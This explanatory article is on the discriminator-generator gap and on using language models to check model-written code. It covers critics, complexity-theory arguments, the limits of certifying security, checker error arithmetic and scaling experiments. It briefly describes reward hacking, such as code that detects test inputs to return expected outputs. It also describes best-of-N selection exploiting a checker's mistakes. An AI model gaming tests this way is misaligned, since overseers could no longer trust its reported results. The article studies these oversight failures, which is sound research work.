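# The Discriminator-Generator Gap in AI Models and Its Use for Checking Generated Code

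## What the gap is and where the idea came from

The discriminator-generator gap is the amount by which a language model's ability to judge answers exceeds its ability to produce them on the same task. For example, a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, may write a faulty function but correctly identify it as faulty when someone pastes it back and asks whether it works. The gap varies from task to task and may be zero or negative. The idea comes from research on how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily evaluate. It matters for programming because models now write more code than people can read, and a positive gap would let models review some of it.

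### One function, three roles

A small example from McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, shows what the abilities are. The task is to write a Python function that takes a file path and opens the file, but refuses any file outside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT wrote a solution that, in simplified form, works like this:

```python
def get_file(path):
    full = os.path.abspath(path)
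    if not full.startswith("/safedir"):
        raise PermissionError
    return open(full)
```

The call to `abspath` turns the request into a full path and resolves any ".." steps. Then `startswith` checks whether the result begins with "/safedir". Because it compares only characters, a different directory whose path begins with the same characters also passes the check.

| Path requested | What should happen | What happens |
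|---|---|---|
| /safedir/report.txt | opens | opens |
| /etc/passwd | refused | refused |
| /safedir/../etc/passwd | refused | refused |
| /safedir_old/secret | refused | opens |
| /safedir/link, a symbolic link to /etc/passwd | refused | opens |

In this example, ChatGPT was the **generator**, the model that produces an answer. A **discriminator** receives the task and an answer, and decides whether the answer is good or bad. It doesn't need to explain why. The right verdict for this function is "bad". The verdict can also be a number. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) took the probability that the model gave to "yes, this answer has flaws" and divided it by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". A discriminator can use such numbers to rank answers as well as reject them.

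A **critic** describes in words what is wrong. McAleese and colleagues trained a GPT-4 model, CriticGPT, for this role. It commented that the function's `startswith` test is insecure, that users could get round it with symbolic links or similarly named directories, and that `os.path.commonpath` or a more robust method would be better. Both weaknesses exist, but `commonpath` fixes only the one involving directory names. It compares whole directory names, so it blocks "/safedir_old", but neither it nor `abspath` follows symbolic links. The path in the last row of the table would still open unless the programmer resolved the links first.

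One model can play all three roles under different instructions. Saunders and colleagues trained single models on all of them at once, expecting that if a model could understand a mistake as a generator, it could then also understand it as a critic. Even so, a model may rate the function as bad without being able to point to `startswith`, perhaps because the code resembles other code that had bugs. The **discriminator-critic gap** is how far a model's ability to recognise bad answers exceeds its ability to explain their flaws. The gap matters whenever a person has to act on the rating, because without an explanation they have to find the flaw themselves.

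A critic might in principle outdo a discriminator. Saunders and colleagues give an example, which they mark as speculative, of a common security flaw that no human has discovered. Human labels could not teach a discriminator to reject code with that flaw, because the labellers would approve it. A critic trained to write comments that people can confirm might still describe the flaw, since people can often follow an explanation of something they would never have found.

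### Correct code and secure code

A programmer who tried the function on a few files inside and outside "/safedir", as in the first three rows of the table, would see it behave properly every time. To find the failure in the fourth row, someone has to think of another directory whose name begins with "safedir", which an attacker has a reason to do.

A **specification** states, in words or formal logic, what a program must do, and code is correct if it meets its specification. Experimenters can rarely check this directly, so they run a trusted test suite, called **reference tests**, and count code as correct if it passes. A **vulnerability** is a flaw that an attacker can use to make a program do something its owner did not intend, and secure code has none. Reference tests sample only the inputs their writers thought of, whereas security depends on every input an attacker could choose.

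*SPLASH* (2026) defines a "security hallucination" as a program that passes every functional test and fails at least one security test. The "/safedir" function fits that definition if the functional tests stop at the third row. Under a strict reading, it also breaks its specification, because the task forbade files outside the directory. But many specifications do not mention attackers, so code can meet every stated requirement and still be unsafe.

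### How a checker goes wrong

A **checker** is anything that accepts or rejects code. Examples include discriminators, critics, test suites, static analysers (which inspect code without running it) and proof checkers (which verify each step of a mathematical proof that code meets a formal specification).

A checker makes a **false acceptance** when it passes wrong or insecure code, and raises a **false alarm** when it rejects or complains about sound code. These names are clearer than "false positive", which researchers use for either error, depending on whether they count a pass or a complaint as positive. **Recall** is the share of real flaws that a checker reports, and **precision** is the share of its reports that are real flaws. Suppose that 20 of 100 functions each contain one flaw, and a checker complains about 25 functions, 15 of them flawed. Its recall is 15 out of 20, or 75%, and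 its precision is 15 out of 25, or 60%. It has made five false acceptances and raised ten false alarms. A checker that rejected all 100 functions would have perfect recall but be useless, so a recall figure means little without a figure for false alarms. Critics tend to raise false alarms when their instructions always demand a complaint. Saunders and colleagues made their model critique even perfect answers, and used separate scores to decide whether each critique was worth showing.

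In **best-of-N selection**, a program samples N answers from the generator and keeps the one that a checker scores highest. With ten versions of the "/safedir" function, this helps if at least one version compares directories properly and the checker scores it highest. If all ten use `startswith`, the selected version will be flawed whichever one it is. Developers can also train the generator on the checker's scores, but this brings the risk of **reward hacking**, in which the model earns a high score without doing the intended task, for instance by writing code that detects the test inputs and returns the expected outputs.

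### The name and its variants

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI experimented mainly with text summaries. They credit Alex Gray in their acknowledgements with coining "generator-discriminator gap". They defined two more gaps, one between critic and discriminator and one between generator and critic, and used best-of-N selection to compare all three abilities on one scale. For many tasks, they expected generation to be harder than discrimination, and explaining a flaw to be harder than recognising it, but they saw no general order between generating and criticising. For example, a person may smile well for photographs but be unable to say why another smile looks false, yet find it easier to criticise a poor plot than to write a good story. Jan Leike, a co-author of the paper, later wrote about the "discriminator-critique gap" in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*.

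The commonest name today is "generation-verification gap", with "verification-generation gap" and "solver-verifier gap" as variants. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave it an exact definition. Let J(f) be the average quality of the answers that a generator f produces. Let a verifier g score those answers, and reweight them by the scores, in the simplest case by throwing away every answer below a threshold. Then

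gap(f, g) = J(f after reweighting by g) − J(f).

If 60% of a model's functions are correct, and 75% of those that pass its own filter are correct, the gap is 15 percentage points. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each prompt by the room left for improvement. For a single prompt with these figures, the relative gap is 15 of a possible 40 points, or 37.5%.

This quantity is the gain from filtering, which is not quite the same as the difference between a model's ability to judge answers and its ability to generate them. A model that gave the same answer every time would have a gap of zero however good its judgement, because the filter would have no alternatives to choose from. A model that was always right would also have a gap of zero, because filtering could not improve its answers.

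In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) criticise researchers for speaking of "the" gap across very different settings, and they distinguish at least three kinds. A factual gap is the difference between recalling that Paris is the capital of France and recognising it. A computational gap exists where finding a solution takes more work than checking one. An aesthetic gap exists where a judge can prefer the better piece of writing without being able to match it. The gap for code is mostly computational, since running the program can often settle whether the code is correct. But the "/safedir" flaw is partly factual, because whoever remembers that `startswith` is a poor test for directories will spot it at once, with almost no computation.

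Generative adversarial networks, an older technique for producing images and other data, also have a "generator" and a "discriminator". Their discriminator is a network that learns to tell generated samples from real ones, rather than good answers from bad ones.

### Three claims that travel together

Leike's essay defends the principle that "evaluation is easier than generation". This phrase can mean at least three different things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

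In one sense, the gap is a difference in ability, meaning that a model judges answers better than it generates them. To test this, researchers compare how often a model's verdicts are right with how often its answers are right. Guessing at random gets half of all evenly balanced yes-or-no questions right but doesn't produce working functions, so Davidson and colleagues subtract from the verification score the score a judge could get by always giving the more likely verdict.

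Another is that checking takes less work than generating. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) argue that finding a correct change to a program often requires a broad search, while refuting a proposed change usually needs only a few well-aimed guesses and checks. A single call with "/safedir_old/secret" is one such check. But a quick checker is not necessarily accurate, since it may be quick because it looks at very little.

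The last is that a model knows of a flaw but does not use that knowledge when writing. Here, "knows" means only that the model reports the flaw when asked. *Broken by Default* (2026) describes an experiment with 89 pieces of model-written code, each containing a vulnerability that an automated theorem prover had confirmed. The researchers gave each piece back to the model that had written it and asked for a security review, and the models recognised 70 of the 89 (79%) as vulnerable. The paper calls this a "generation–review asymmetry". The 79% measures only recall, because all 89 pieces were flawed, and a model that called all code vulnerable would have scored 100%. *SoK* (2026), a survey of secure code generation, uses the related term "knowledge-actuation gap" for models that recognise a principle of secure coding in plain language but fail to apply it in their code.

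The claims call for different remedies. If the model has the knowledge but doesn't use it when generating, a better instruction to the generator might help as much as a separate checker. If the checker's advantage comes from new information, such as what the code does when it runs, no instruction to the generator will supply it. A model could also be better at judging code than at writing it but use far more computation to judge, in which case its real advantage in accuracy would not save computation.

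### The practical proposal

These claims underlie the proposal to have a model check code that it or another model wrote, because people cannot read it all. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI generated about half of the new code at Google by early 2026. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) relays figures from Meta showing that, over the past year, changes per developer per month rose by 51% and significant lines per change rose by 106%. If the two figures cover the same developers, each developer now produces roughly three times as many significant lines as a year earlier. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours is falling.

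In the more cautious version of the proposal, a person still decides. Leike argued for this version in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, saying that people are poor at finding subtle bugs in a large body of code but can much more easily tell whether a possible bug is real once a model points to it. Anyone who reads CriticGPT's comment, for example, can check it by creating a directory called "/safedir_old". This version needs a critic, and each false alarm takes up a person's time. In the bolder version, the checker's verdict alone determines whether code goes into the product. A discriminator is enough for this, but any bad code it accepts goes straight into the product.

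Many organisations already use models to check code that models wrote. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review code those agents wrote. The figure deserves some caution because the survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review. Trębacz and colleagues describe OpenAI's coding system, Codex, as using one underlying model both to write code and to review it.

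It is less clear whether this relieves people. Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found no correlation between using AI for review and having less difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes. Gekker and colleagues list as an open question how much a model's criticism of its own code improves the code's security. Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, rejects the approach, arguing that a probabilistic checker reviewing probabilistically generated code will miss the long tail of rare bugs, which a patient attacker will find. The problem is most worrying when the same model writes and checks the code. A model that hasn't learned the difference between comparing characters and comparing directories will write the `startswith` test and then approve it on review.

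## Why checking code might be easier than writing it, and when it is not

A model can usefully review code it could not reliably have written only if checking is sometimes easier than writing. People who expect checking to be easier often appeal to complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much computation they need. Their argument works well for finding bugs but poorly for showing that there are none.

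### The argument from complexity theory

The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The class NP contains, roughly, the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. One NP problem is finding true-or-false values for the variables in a logical formula that make the whole formula true. A formula with 50 variables has 2^50 combinations of values, about a quadrillion, and trying them one by one may mean going through most of them. Checking one combination takes a single pass through the formula.

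Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the proposed solution and quickly solve the problem itself. The P ≠ NP conjecture is that some problems are quick to check but not quick to solve. Leike notes in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that most computer scientists believe this conjecture. Saunders and colleagues compare it to their expectation of a positive discriminator-generator gap.

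P versus NP is only an analogy here. It concerns how exact algorithms perform on the hardest inputs as input size grows, whereas a language model has a fixed size, makes mistakes and is mostly used on ordinary cases. A proof that P ≠ NP would not show that any particular model judges code better than it writes it.

The gap also varies between tasks that look alike. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, and is easy to compute but very hard to run backwards. Saunders and colleagues observe that the gap might be large for inverting a hash but absent for computing one. Leike adds a case in which checking is harder than generating.

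| Task | Producing an answer | Checking an answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute the hash of a given file | run the function once | run the function once | none |
| Find a file that has a given hash | guess an enormous number of files | run the function once | large |
| Produce the hash of any picture of a dog | run the function once | find out whether some dog picture gives this string | negative |

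In an appendix, Saunders and colleagues extend the comparison to critics. They treat a person as a machine limited to polynomial time and a model as having unlimited computation, and ask which problems the person could reliably train the model to solve. If the model learns by imitating people's solutions, people have to solve each problem first, so the answer is P. If people only judge the model's solutions, the answer rises to NP. A critic adds one more level of the "polynomial hierarchy", a ladder of classes built on top of NP. The typical problem on that level asks whether

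there is an answer such that every critique of it is invalid.

The person now only has to judge the critiques instead of the answer. A second model that criticises those critiques would add another level. This depends on the critic finding a valid critique whenever one exists, which is plausible for a model with unlimited computation but not for a real one.

### Writing, refuting and certifying

If the answer is a program and a critique is an input on which it fails, the same form describes programming. Let R(p, x) mean that program p does what its specification requires on input x. There are then three tasks:

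- **Writing** means finding a p for which R(p, x) holds on every x.
- **Refuting** means taking a given p and finding one x on which R(p, x) fails.
- **Certifying** means taking a given p and showing that no such x exists.

A single path, "/safedir_old/secret", was enough to refute the "/safedir" function, and anyone can confirm the failure by running the function once. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike described the ideal bug report as one that names an input and the line that goes wrong, so the reader only has to look there. However, he acknowledged in the discussion that proving a bug may take a complicated test case, and that people may then need a second assistant to look for bugs in the test.

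When a model reports that code has no bugs, the reader can't confirm it by running a single test. A function that takes two 32-bit integers has 2^64 possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years. *Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) describes program testing as a setting with one-sided evidence, in which wrong programs eventually fail but nothing ever confirms a right one. It contrasts testing with type checking and formal proof, where a machine can give a definite verdict. But a type checker establishes only narrow properties, such as that a program never adds a number to a piece of text, and a proof checker needs someone to supply a proof. A model's report that it found no bugs is only as reliable as its search, and a model that skimmed the code can give the same report as one that traced every path.

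Security is mostly a certifying task, because an attacker can choose any input, however rare, and needs only one way in. If a program has 20 vulnerabilities and a reviewer has a 95% chance of finding each, independently of the others, the chance of finding all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Individual vulnerabilities are still easy to confirm, because the reviewer can demonstrate the attack on a test copy of the system. A model may therefore be very good at finding vulnerabilities but unreliable at certifying that code is secure.

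Confirming that code works is usually easy only if the reviewer can run it. Leike leaves open whether evaluating code is still easier than writing it when the reviewer can't run it, for instance because it may contain a trojan. He suggests that rewriting the code from scratch could then be easier than finding a hidden flaw. The option to rewrite limits how much effort checking can require, but only for reviewers who could have written the code themselves, and they have the least need for checking to be easier than writing.

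### What Rice's theorem does and does not rule out

Leike mentions Rice's theorem in support of this doubt. The theorem concerns properties of a program's behavior, rather than its text, that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of this kind. One example is "never opens a file outside /safedir".

The reason is easiest to see by supposing that a perfect checker for this property existed. Take any program Q, block its access to files, and put it inside this function:

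```python
def get_file(path):
    run_without_file_access(Q)
    return open("/etc/passwd")
```

The function opens a forbidden file if and only if Q finishes, so the perfect checker could determine whether Q finishes by checking `get_file`. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every Q, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

The theorem rules out only a checker that handles every program, always finishes, makes no false acceptances and raises no false alarms. Developers can avoid this limit by giving up any one of these properties, and the natural choice is to allow false alarms. A checker can then reject whatever it cannot verify, which means rejecting some sound code but never accepting bad code. Developers can also restrict the form programs may take. One commenter on the forum post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* gives the example of websites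 that let users write in Markdown, a simple formatting language, because it is hard to show that arbitrary HTML is harmless. Another points out that a program with no loops or recursive calls obviously finishes. The theorem does not apply to such easy cases, and it limits human reviewers as much as models.

Certifying that a program is correct remains harder than refuting it, even with unlimited time. If every test run finishes, a machine that tries inputs in order will eventually find any failure that exists, but it will search forever if there is none. Proof does not fully solve this problem, because any consistent set of axioms leaves some correct programs without a proof that they are correct. The essay *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* uses results like these to argue that correctness takes effort that no tool can eliminate. However, these results describe the hardest programs,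 which a programmer who wants to be understood does not need to write.

### The dispute over evaluation and generation

Leike relies more on everyday cases than on P and NP. Spectators can tell who is winning a game that they could not play well, and buyers can compare smartphones that they could not build. His most quantitative example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. Much of that agreement could be chance, since two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement also shows only that reviewers share a standard, which may not pick out the papers that are right.

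*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, makes a more qualified case. Some tasks, such as Sudoku, are far easier to check than to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers, or someone else's data-processing code, takes about as much effort as doing the work yourself. A claim that a new diet is healthy is harder to check than to make. Wei's most useful point for programming is that people can make a task easier to check by preparing in advance. Checking code by reading it is tedious, but with ample tests a machine can check each attempt in seconds. Wei concludes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, a principle he calls "verifier's law."

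This preparation takes effort, however, because someone has to think of "/safedir_old" before a test can include it. The effort is more worthwhile when thousands of attempts at one task go through the same tests, as in training, than when a developer needs one function once. Wei also says that any layperson can quickly verify that a site like Instagram is working properly, which is true of what a visitor sees but not of hidden faults, such as leaks of private messages.

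AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that people think checking is easier than solving because they generalize from a biased sample. NP consists of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so P ≠ NP supports only the claim that checking is easier than solving when checking is easy. His counterexample is writing a program that halts. Anyone can do this, but no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts.

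Several replies objected that this example compares two different tasks, since the writer produces one program of their own choosing while the checker has to handle every possible program. A client who wants a program that halts can send back any program that does not obviously halt. The main opponent in the comments compared this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile is barely over six inches, the person who asked for it can request a taller one instead of finding a better ruler.

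Wentworth's side answered that sending back doubtful cases fails against an adversary, who will look for programs that seem obviously fine and are not. The opponent agreed that verifying the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software. But they argued that people can delegate work to AI as long as a correct claim of a flaw is easy to verify, since other AI systems can look for the flaws. They asked for an example of a vulnerability that is hard to confirm. Wentworth's side answered that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common. The opponent replied that software offers a way to settle the matter, because someone who cannot follow the explanation of an attack can still watch it succeed. They also cited the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and said that laypeople can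 recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone points them out.

Most of this disagreement disappears once we separate showing that a flaw exists from guaranteeing that there are none. The opponent is right that a reported flaw is easy to confirm, and Wentworth is right that a guarantee is not. One commenter asked what is gained by repeatedly finding and fixing problems if nobody can trust the final report that all is well. The process does remove flaws, at a rate that depends on the checker's recall, but it can't show how many are left.

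In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth contrasts his views with those of Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. He argues that most of the goods in his house have flaws he did not know to look for when he bought them. A comment under the post applies the argument to a contractor who delivers a large piece of C code. Formal verification tools are meant to show that the code does what the client wants and has no security holes, but stating what the client wants in a formal language takes at least as much work as writing the code.

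Critics of the post replied that these examples show that checking is hard, not that it is harder than making. A buyer who overlooks a keyboard's flaws could hardly have designed a better keyboard. This is a good reply when the alternative to imperfect code is worse code or none. It fails when a single missed flaw is enough to cause disaster, the situation Wentworth says worries him. Another commenter pointed out that people who write their own code can stick to techniques they understand, while reviewers have to deal with whatever the author chose. This may be the best reason to expect trouble with checking code in particular.

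*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper by Alibaba's Qwen Team, argues that the classical asymmetry is reversing for coding agents, because they now produce complex candidate programs easily and reliable verification has become the harder problem. But these programs are only candidates, and producing one that is known to be right still includes the work of checking it. The paper's stronger argument is that tests and grading schemes only approximate what a user wants, and that users often cannot fully say what they want until a failure shows them what they left out. In such cases nobody has written down R(p, x), which affects refuting a program too, since two people can watch the same run and disagree about whether it went wrong.

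### The arithmetic of an imperfect checker

In the discussion under *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Leike remarked that accepting bad work is much worse than rejecting good work, because computation can make up for the good work that a checker rejects. He was writing about research proposals, but this comparison applies equally to code. He doubted that people could meet the standard of never accepting a bad proposal.

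Suppose that 30% of a generator's samples are correct, and that a checker accepts 90% of correct code and 20% of wrong code. Out of 1,000 samples, it accepts 270 of the 300 correct ones and 140 of the 700 wrong ones, so 66% of the accepted samples (270 of 410) are correct. Rejecting a sample and drawing another does not change this figure. It takes 2.4 attempts on average to get an acceptance, but an accepted program is equally likely to be correct whether it was the first attempt or the fiftieth.

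The calculation is simpler in odds:

odds after the check = odds before × (share of correct code accepted ÷ share of wrong code accepted).

This checker multiplies the odds by 90 ÷ 20, or 4.5. A second checker with the same error rates multiplies them by 4.5 again if its errors are independent of the first checker's. If it makes identical errors, it accepts the same 410 programs and leaves the odds unchanged.

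| Samples correct before any check | After one checker | After a second with independent errors | After a second with identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 66% | 90% | 66% |
| 5% | 19% | 52% | 19% |

Real pairs of checkers fall somewhere between the last two columns. If the second checker passes half of the wrong code that got past the first, instead of 20%, the figure in the top row is 78%. Independence is hard to achieve because some bugs are subtle enough to escape almost any reader, and models trained on similar code may miss the same bugs. Checking twice with one model can catch bugs it missed by chance, but not bugs it is unable to recognize. A second independent checker also raises the share of correct code rejected from 10% to 19%, but sampling more programs can make up for that.

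The 5% row represents a hard task, where only 5% of the generated programs are correct. Even if a checker accepts 90% of correct programs and only 20% of wrong ones, about four in five of the programs it accepts are wrong. If it accepted every correct program, the share of accepted programs that are correct would rise only from 19% to 21%. If it instead accepted 2% of wrong programs rather than 20%, that share would rise to 70%.

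Resampling can even lower the share of accepted code that is correct when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose that 55% of samples are correct on half of the tasks and only 5% on the other half, so that the average is still 30%. If the generator gets one attempt per task, accepted code is correct 66% of the time, as before. If it keeps trying until the checker accepts something on every task, accepted code is correct 85% of the time on the easy tasks and 19% on the hard ones, an average of 52%. The average falls because the extra attempts lead to more accepted programs on the hard tasks, and most of those programs are wrong. A system that gave up after a few rejections would leave more tasks unsolved, but a larger share of the programs it delivered would be correct.

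### Selecting by score

A checker that gives scores rather than yes-or-no verdicts can do better, since best-of-N selection lets a larger sample keep raising the quality of the winner. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, work out an idealised case in which the true quality of the samples and the checker's scores both follow bell curves, with a correlation of ρ between them. On average, the selected sample lies above the mean, in standard deviations, by

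ρ × (the expected maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve) ≈ ρ√(2 ln N).

A checker with ρ = 0.5 thus gains half as much from selection as a perfect one. Making up the difference takes many more samples, because the maximum grows slowly as samples are added. For large N, the checker needs about N^(1/ρ²) samples to match a perfect checker with N samples, which is N^4 when ρ = 0.5. This formula overestimates the number needed when N is small. For N = 4 it gives 256 samples, while the exact calculation gives about 31.

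In this idealised case, more sampling always helps, if only slightly. Reddy M and Karmakar built a test in which it did not. They sampled programs in a tiny language with six operations on integers, such as doubling and squaring, and scored each program by the share of eight input-output pairs it got right. One checker ran the programs. The other was a simple statistical model that used only which operations, and which pairs of neighbouring operations, a program contained. With a single sample, the average score was 0.079 with either checker. With 2,048 samples, the score reached 0.831 when the checker ran the programs. With the statistical model, it peaked at around 512 samples and fell to 0.104 by 2,048. In a much larger language, with about ten billion possible programs, the statistical model's results levelled off instead of falling.

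The fall happens because a large sample is more likely to contain the checker's worst mistakes, and best-of-N selection selects for programs that the checker overrates. Suppose that one sample in 1,000 is a wrong program that the checker would score above everything else. The chance of including at least one such program is 1% with 10 samples and 86% with 2,000, and whenever one appears, it is selected. This can happen even if the generator isn't trying to deceive the checker. When Reddy M and Karmakar instructed a model to write code that would win over a language-model judge, it failed to inflate the judge's scores. But choosing among programs that the generator had written honestly produced gaps of 0.53 between the judge's score and the program's real performance.

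Their experiments with language-model judges, on two standard sets of short Python problems, also showed that ordinary correlation poorly predicts how well selection will work. Judges with a correlation of only about 0.12 still achieved 74% of what a perfect checker would have with 32 samples. Selection depends only on the order in which a checker ranks the programs, and a judge can rank good programs at the top even when its scores correlate weakly with quality. A version of the theory based on ranks predicted the results with a median error of about 4%. On both sets of problems, the weaker judge fell further behind the perfect checker as the number of samples grew, while a stronger judge fell behind significantly less.

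## Experiments that compare generation and discrimination in the same model

Best-of-N selection also gives researchers a way to measure the discriminator-generator gap. Writing and judging are hard to compare directly, because a generator's score is the share of its answers that are good, while a discriminator's is the share of its judgments that are correct. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues measured generation, discrimination and critique on the same scale, using the quality of the answer the model ends up with.

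### Putting three abilities on one scale

For each question, the measurement works as follows:

1. To score the generator, take one answer from the model and record its quality.
2. To score the discriminator, take N answers, have the same model rate how likely each is to be flawed, keep the answer with the best rating, and record its quality.
3. To score the critic, take N answers and have the model write a critique of each. A person then judges whether each critique is valid and how severe a flaw it describes. Keep the answer with the least severe critique and record its quality.

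The discriminator-generator gap is the discriminator's average score minus the generator's, and the discriminator-critic gap is the discriminator's average score minus the critic's. The main experiments used N = 2.

Suppose a generator is right 60% of the time. Two independent samples are then both right 36% of the time and both wrong 16% of the time, and in the remaining 48% exactly one is right. The judge's choice matters only in that 48%.

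| Two samples | How often | Right answer kept by a perfect judge | Right answer kept by a judge that picks correctly in 80% of mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| One right | 48% | 48% | 38.4% |
| Both wrong | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 84% | 74.4% |

The imperfect judge has a gap of 14.4 percentage points, out of a possible 24. In general, if the generator is right with probability p and the judge picks correctly in a share q of mixed pairs,

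gap = p(1 − p)(2q − 1).

A judge that guesses at random has q = 0.5 and a gap of zero, and one that does worse than chance has a negative gap. The gap also depends on how often the generator is right, so a good judge can have a small gap. The same 80% judge gains 14.4 points when the generator is right 60% of the time, but only about 3 points when the generator is right 95% or 5% of the time.

Saunders and colleagues preferred this measure to plain accuracy partly because a discriminator can judge many answers correctly just by learning which questions are hard. If it labels every answer to a hard question as flawed, it will usually be correct, but it won't be able to distinguish better answers to that question from worse ones.

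### What the 2022 experiments found

For their main task, Saunders and colleagues trained five models of different strengths to summarise one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story, and to judge and criticise the summaries. Paid labellers wrote more than 6,000 questions, with summaries, about more than 2,000 passages. People's ratings were the standard of quality. The researchers also used four synthetic tasks in which a program could determine the right answer: adding two six-digit numbers, finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, putting words in alphabetical order, and answering multiple-choice questions about a passage. A critique of a sum had to name a wrong digit and give the correct one.

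The discriminator-generator gap was positive on every task, except where a model could not do the task at all. This exception follows from the formula, because a discriminator cannot choose a correct answer if the generator never produces one. The discriminator-critic gap was positive for summaries and logical formulas, but negative for the other three tasks, where the critic did better than the discriminator.

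A critic can score higher than a discriminator under this measure because a person checks its critiques, but nobody checks the discriminator's ratings. Suppose that, in a mixed pair, the critic finds the flaw in the wrong answer 70% of the time, and that the person rejects every invalid complaint. The critic then scores 85%, from those 70% of cases plus half of the rest by chance. It needs to find only 60% of flaws to match the judge in the table. Wild guesses don't lower its score, since the person will discard the bad ones. Saunders and colleagues suspected that the critic's lead would disappear if a model checked the critiques instead, but they did not test this on the synthetic tasks. They also noted that putting a flaw into words, and the extra computation this takes, may help a model notice it.

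For summaries, the discriminator-critic gap stayed about the same as models got stronger. Showing the person eight critiques of each answer instead of one raised the critic's score, but the score stayed below the discriminator's. In a separate test with no person judging, the strongest model had to tell an honest summary from one that a labeller had written to mislead. The model always did better by rating the summaries directly than by rating its own best critique, however many critiques it wrote.

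Saunders and colleagues took this as a sign that models have relevant knowledge they do not express. Some of that knowledge may not concern flaws. They point out that a discriminator might recognise a labeller's writing style and guess that this labeller's summaries are often poor. Such a rating would be useful for selection but would give a human reviewer nothing to check.

The critiques still helped people. Labellers found something to criticise in 54% of the model's summaries without help, and in 78% when they could see eight of the model's critiques. In the deliberately misleading summaries, they found the intended flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% with it. The share of their critiques that the summary's writer considered valid hardly changed, from 73% to 71%. These results also make the measured gaps for summaries less reliable, because they show how many flaws people miss when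 they decide which summary is better.

### Does a stronger model have a larger gap?

Song and colleagues studied how scale affects their generation-verification gap, the gain in accuracy from filtering a generator's answers by a verifier's scores. They tested Qwen, Llama and Yi models that had not been trained to follow instructions, and sampled 128 answers to each question.

On school-level and competition mathematics, some of the smallest models solved a fair number of the problems, but nearly every method of judging their own answers gave them no gain. The relative gap is the gain divided by the room left for improvement. Among larger models, it rose steadily with pretraining compute, at least when the model reasoned about each answer and then scored it from 1 to 10. Song and colleagues conjecture that it rises in proportion to the logarithm of that compute. They found no such trend in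 the gain itself.

Their experiments with mixed pairs of models help explain the difference. This table shows the rise in accuracy on school-level problems, in percentage points, when one Qwen-2 model judged another's answers. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

| Generator | Judge: 0.5B | Judge: 1.5B | Judge: 7B | Judge: 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.6 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 21.6 |
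| 1.5B | 0.1 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 15.1 |
| 7B | −1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| 72B | −3.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

For a given generator, a larger judge nearly always helps more. But when a model judges its own output, increasing its size improves both generation and judging, so the gain from judging barely changes between 1.5B parameters (2.8 points) and 72B (2.3 points).

The relative gap can rise even if the checker does not improve, so a rising gap is weaker evidence of better judgement than it seems. The checker in the earlier example, which accepted 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, raised accuracy from 30% to 66%, which is 51% of the possible improvement. If the generator is right 60% of the time, the same checker raises accuracy to 87%, which is 68% of the possible improvement. Comparisons along each row of the table are better evidence that larger models judge better, because the generator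 stays the same.

When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on the models' own filtered answers, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, regardless of model size, and the answers became less varied. After training, a single attempt was more likely to be correct, but a large batch of attempts was less likely to contain a correct answer, perhaps because filtering had removed rare correct answers. Using one model to check each answer in several ways, and keeping only the answers that passed every check, improved results with less computation. The verdicts correlated only weakly, so even a single model can supply checks that are partly independent.

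### Better generators make errors that are harder to catch

The gains in the table shrink as the generator improves, perhaps only because better generators leave fewer errors to remove. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, separated this effect from changes in the judge's accuracy by measuring how often a judge accepts right answers and how often it rejects wrong ones. They used 15 models, each as both generator and judge, on about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and natural-language reasoning. To compare wrong answers fairly, they kept only problems on which every generator had made at least one error.

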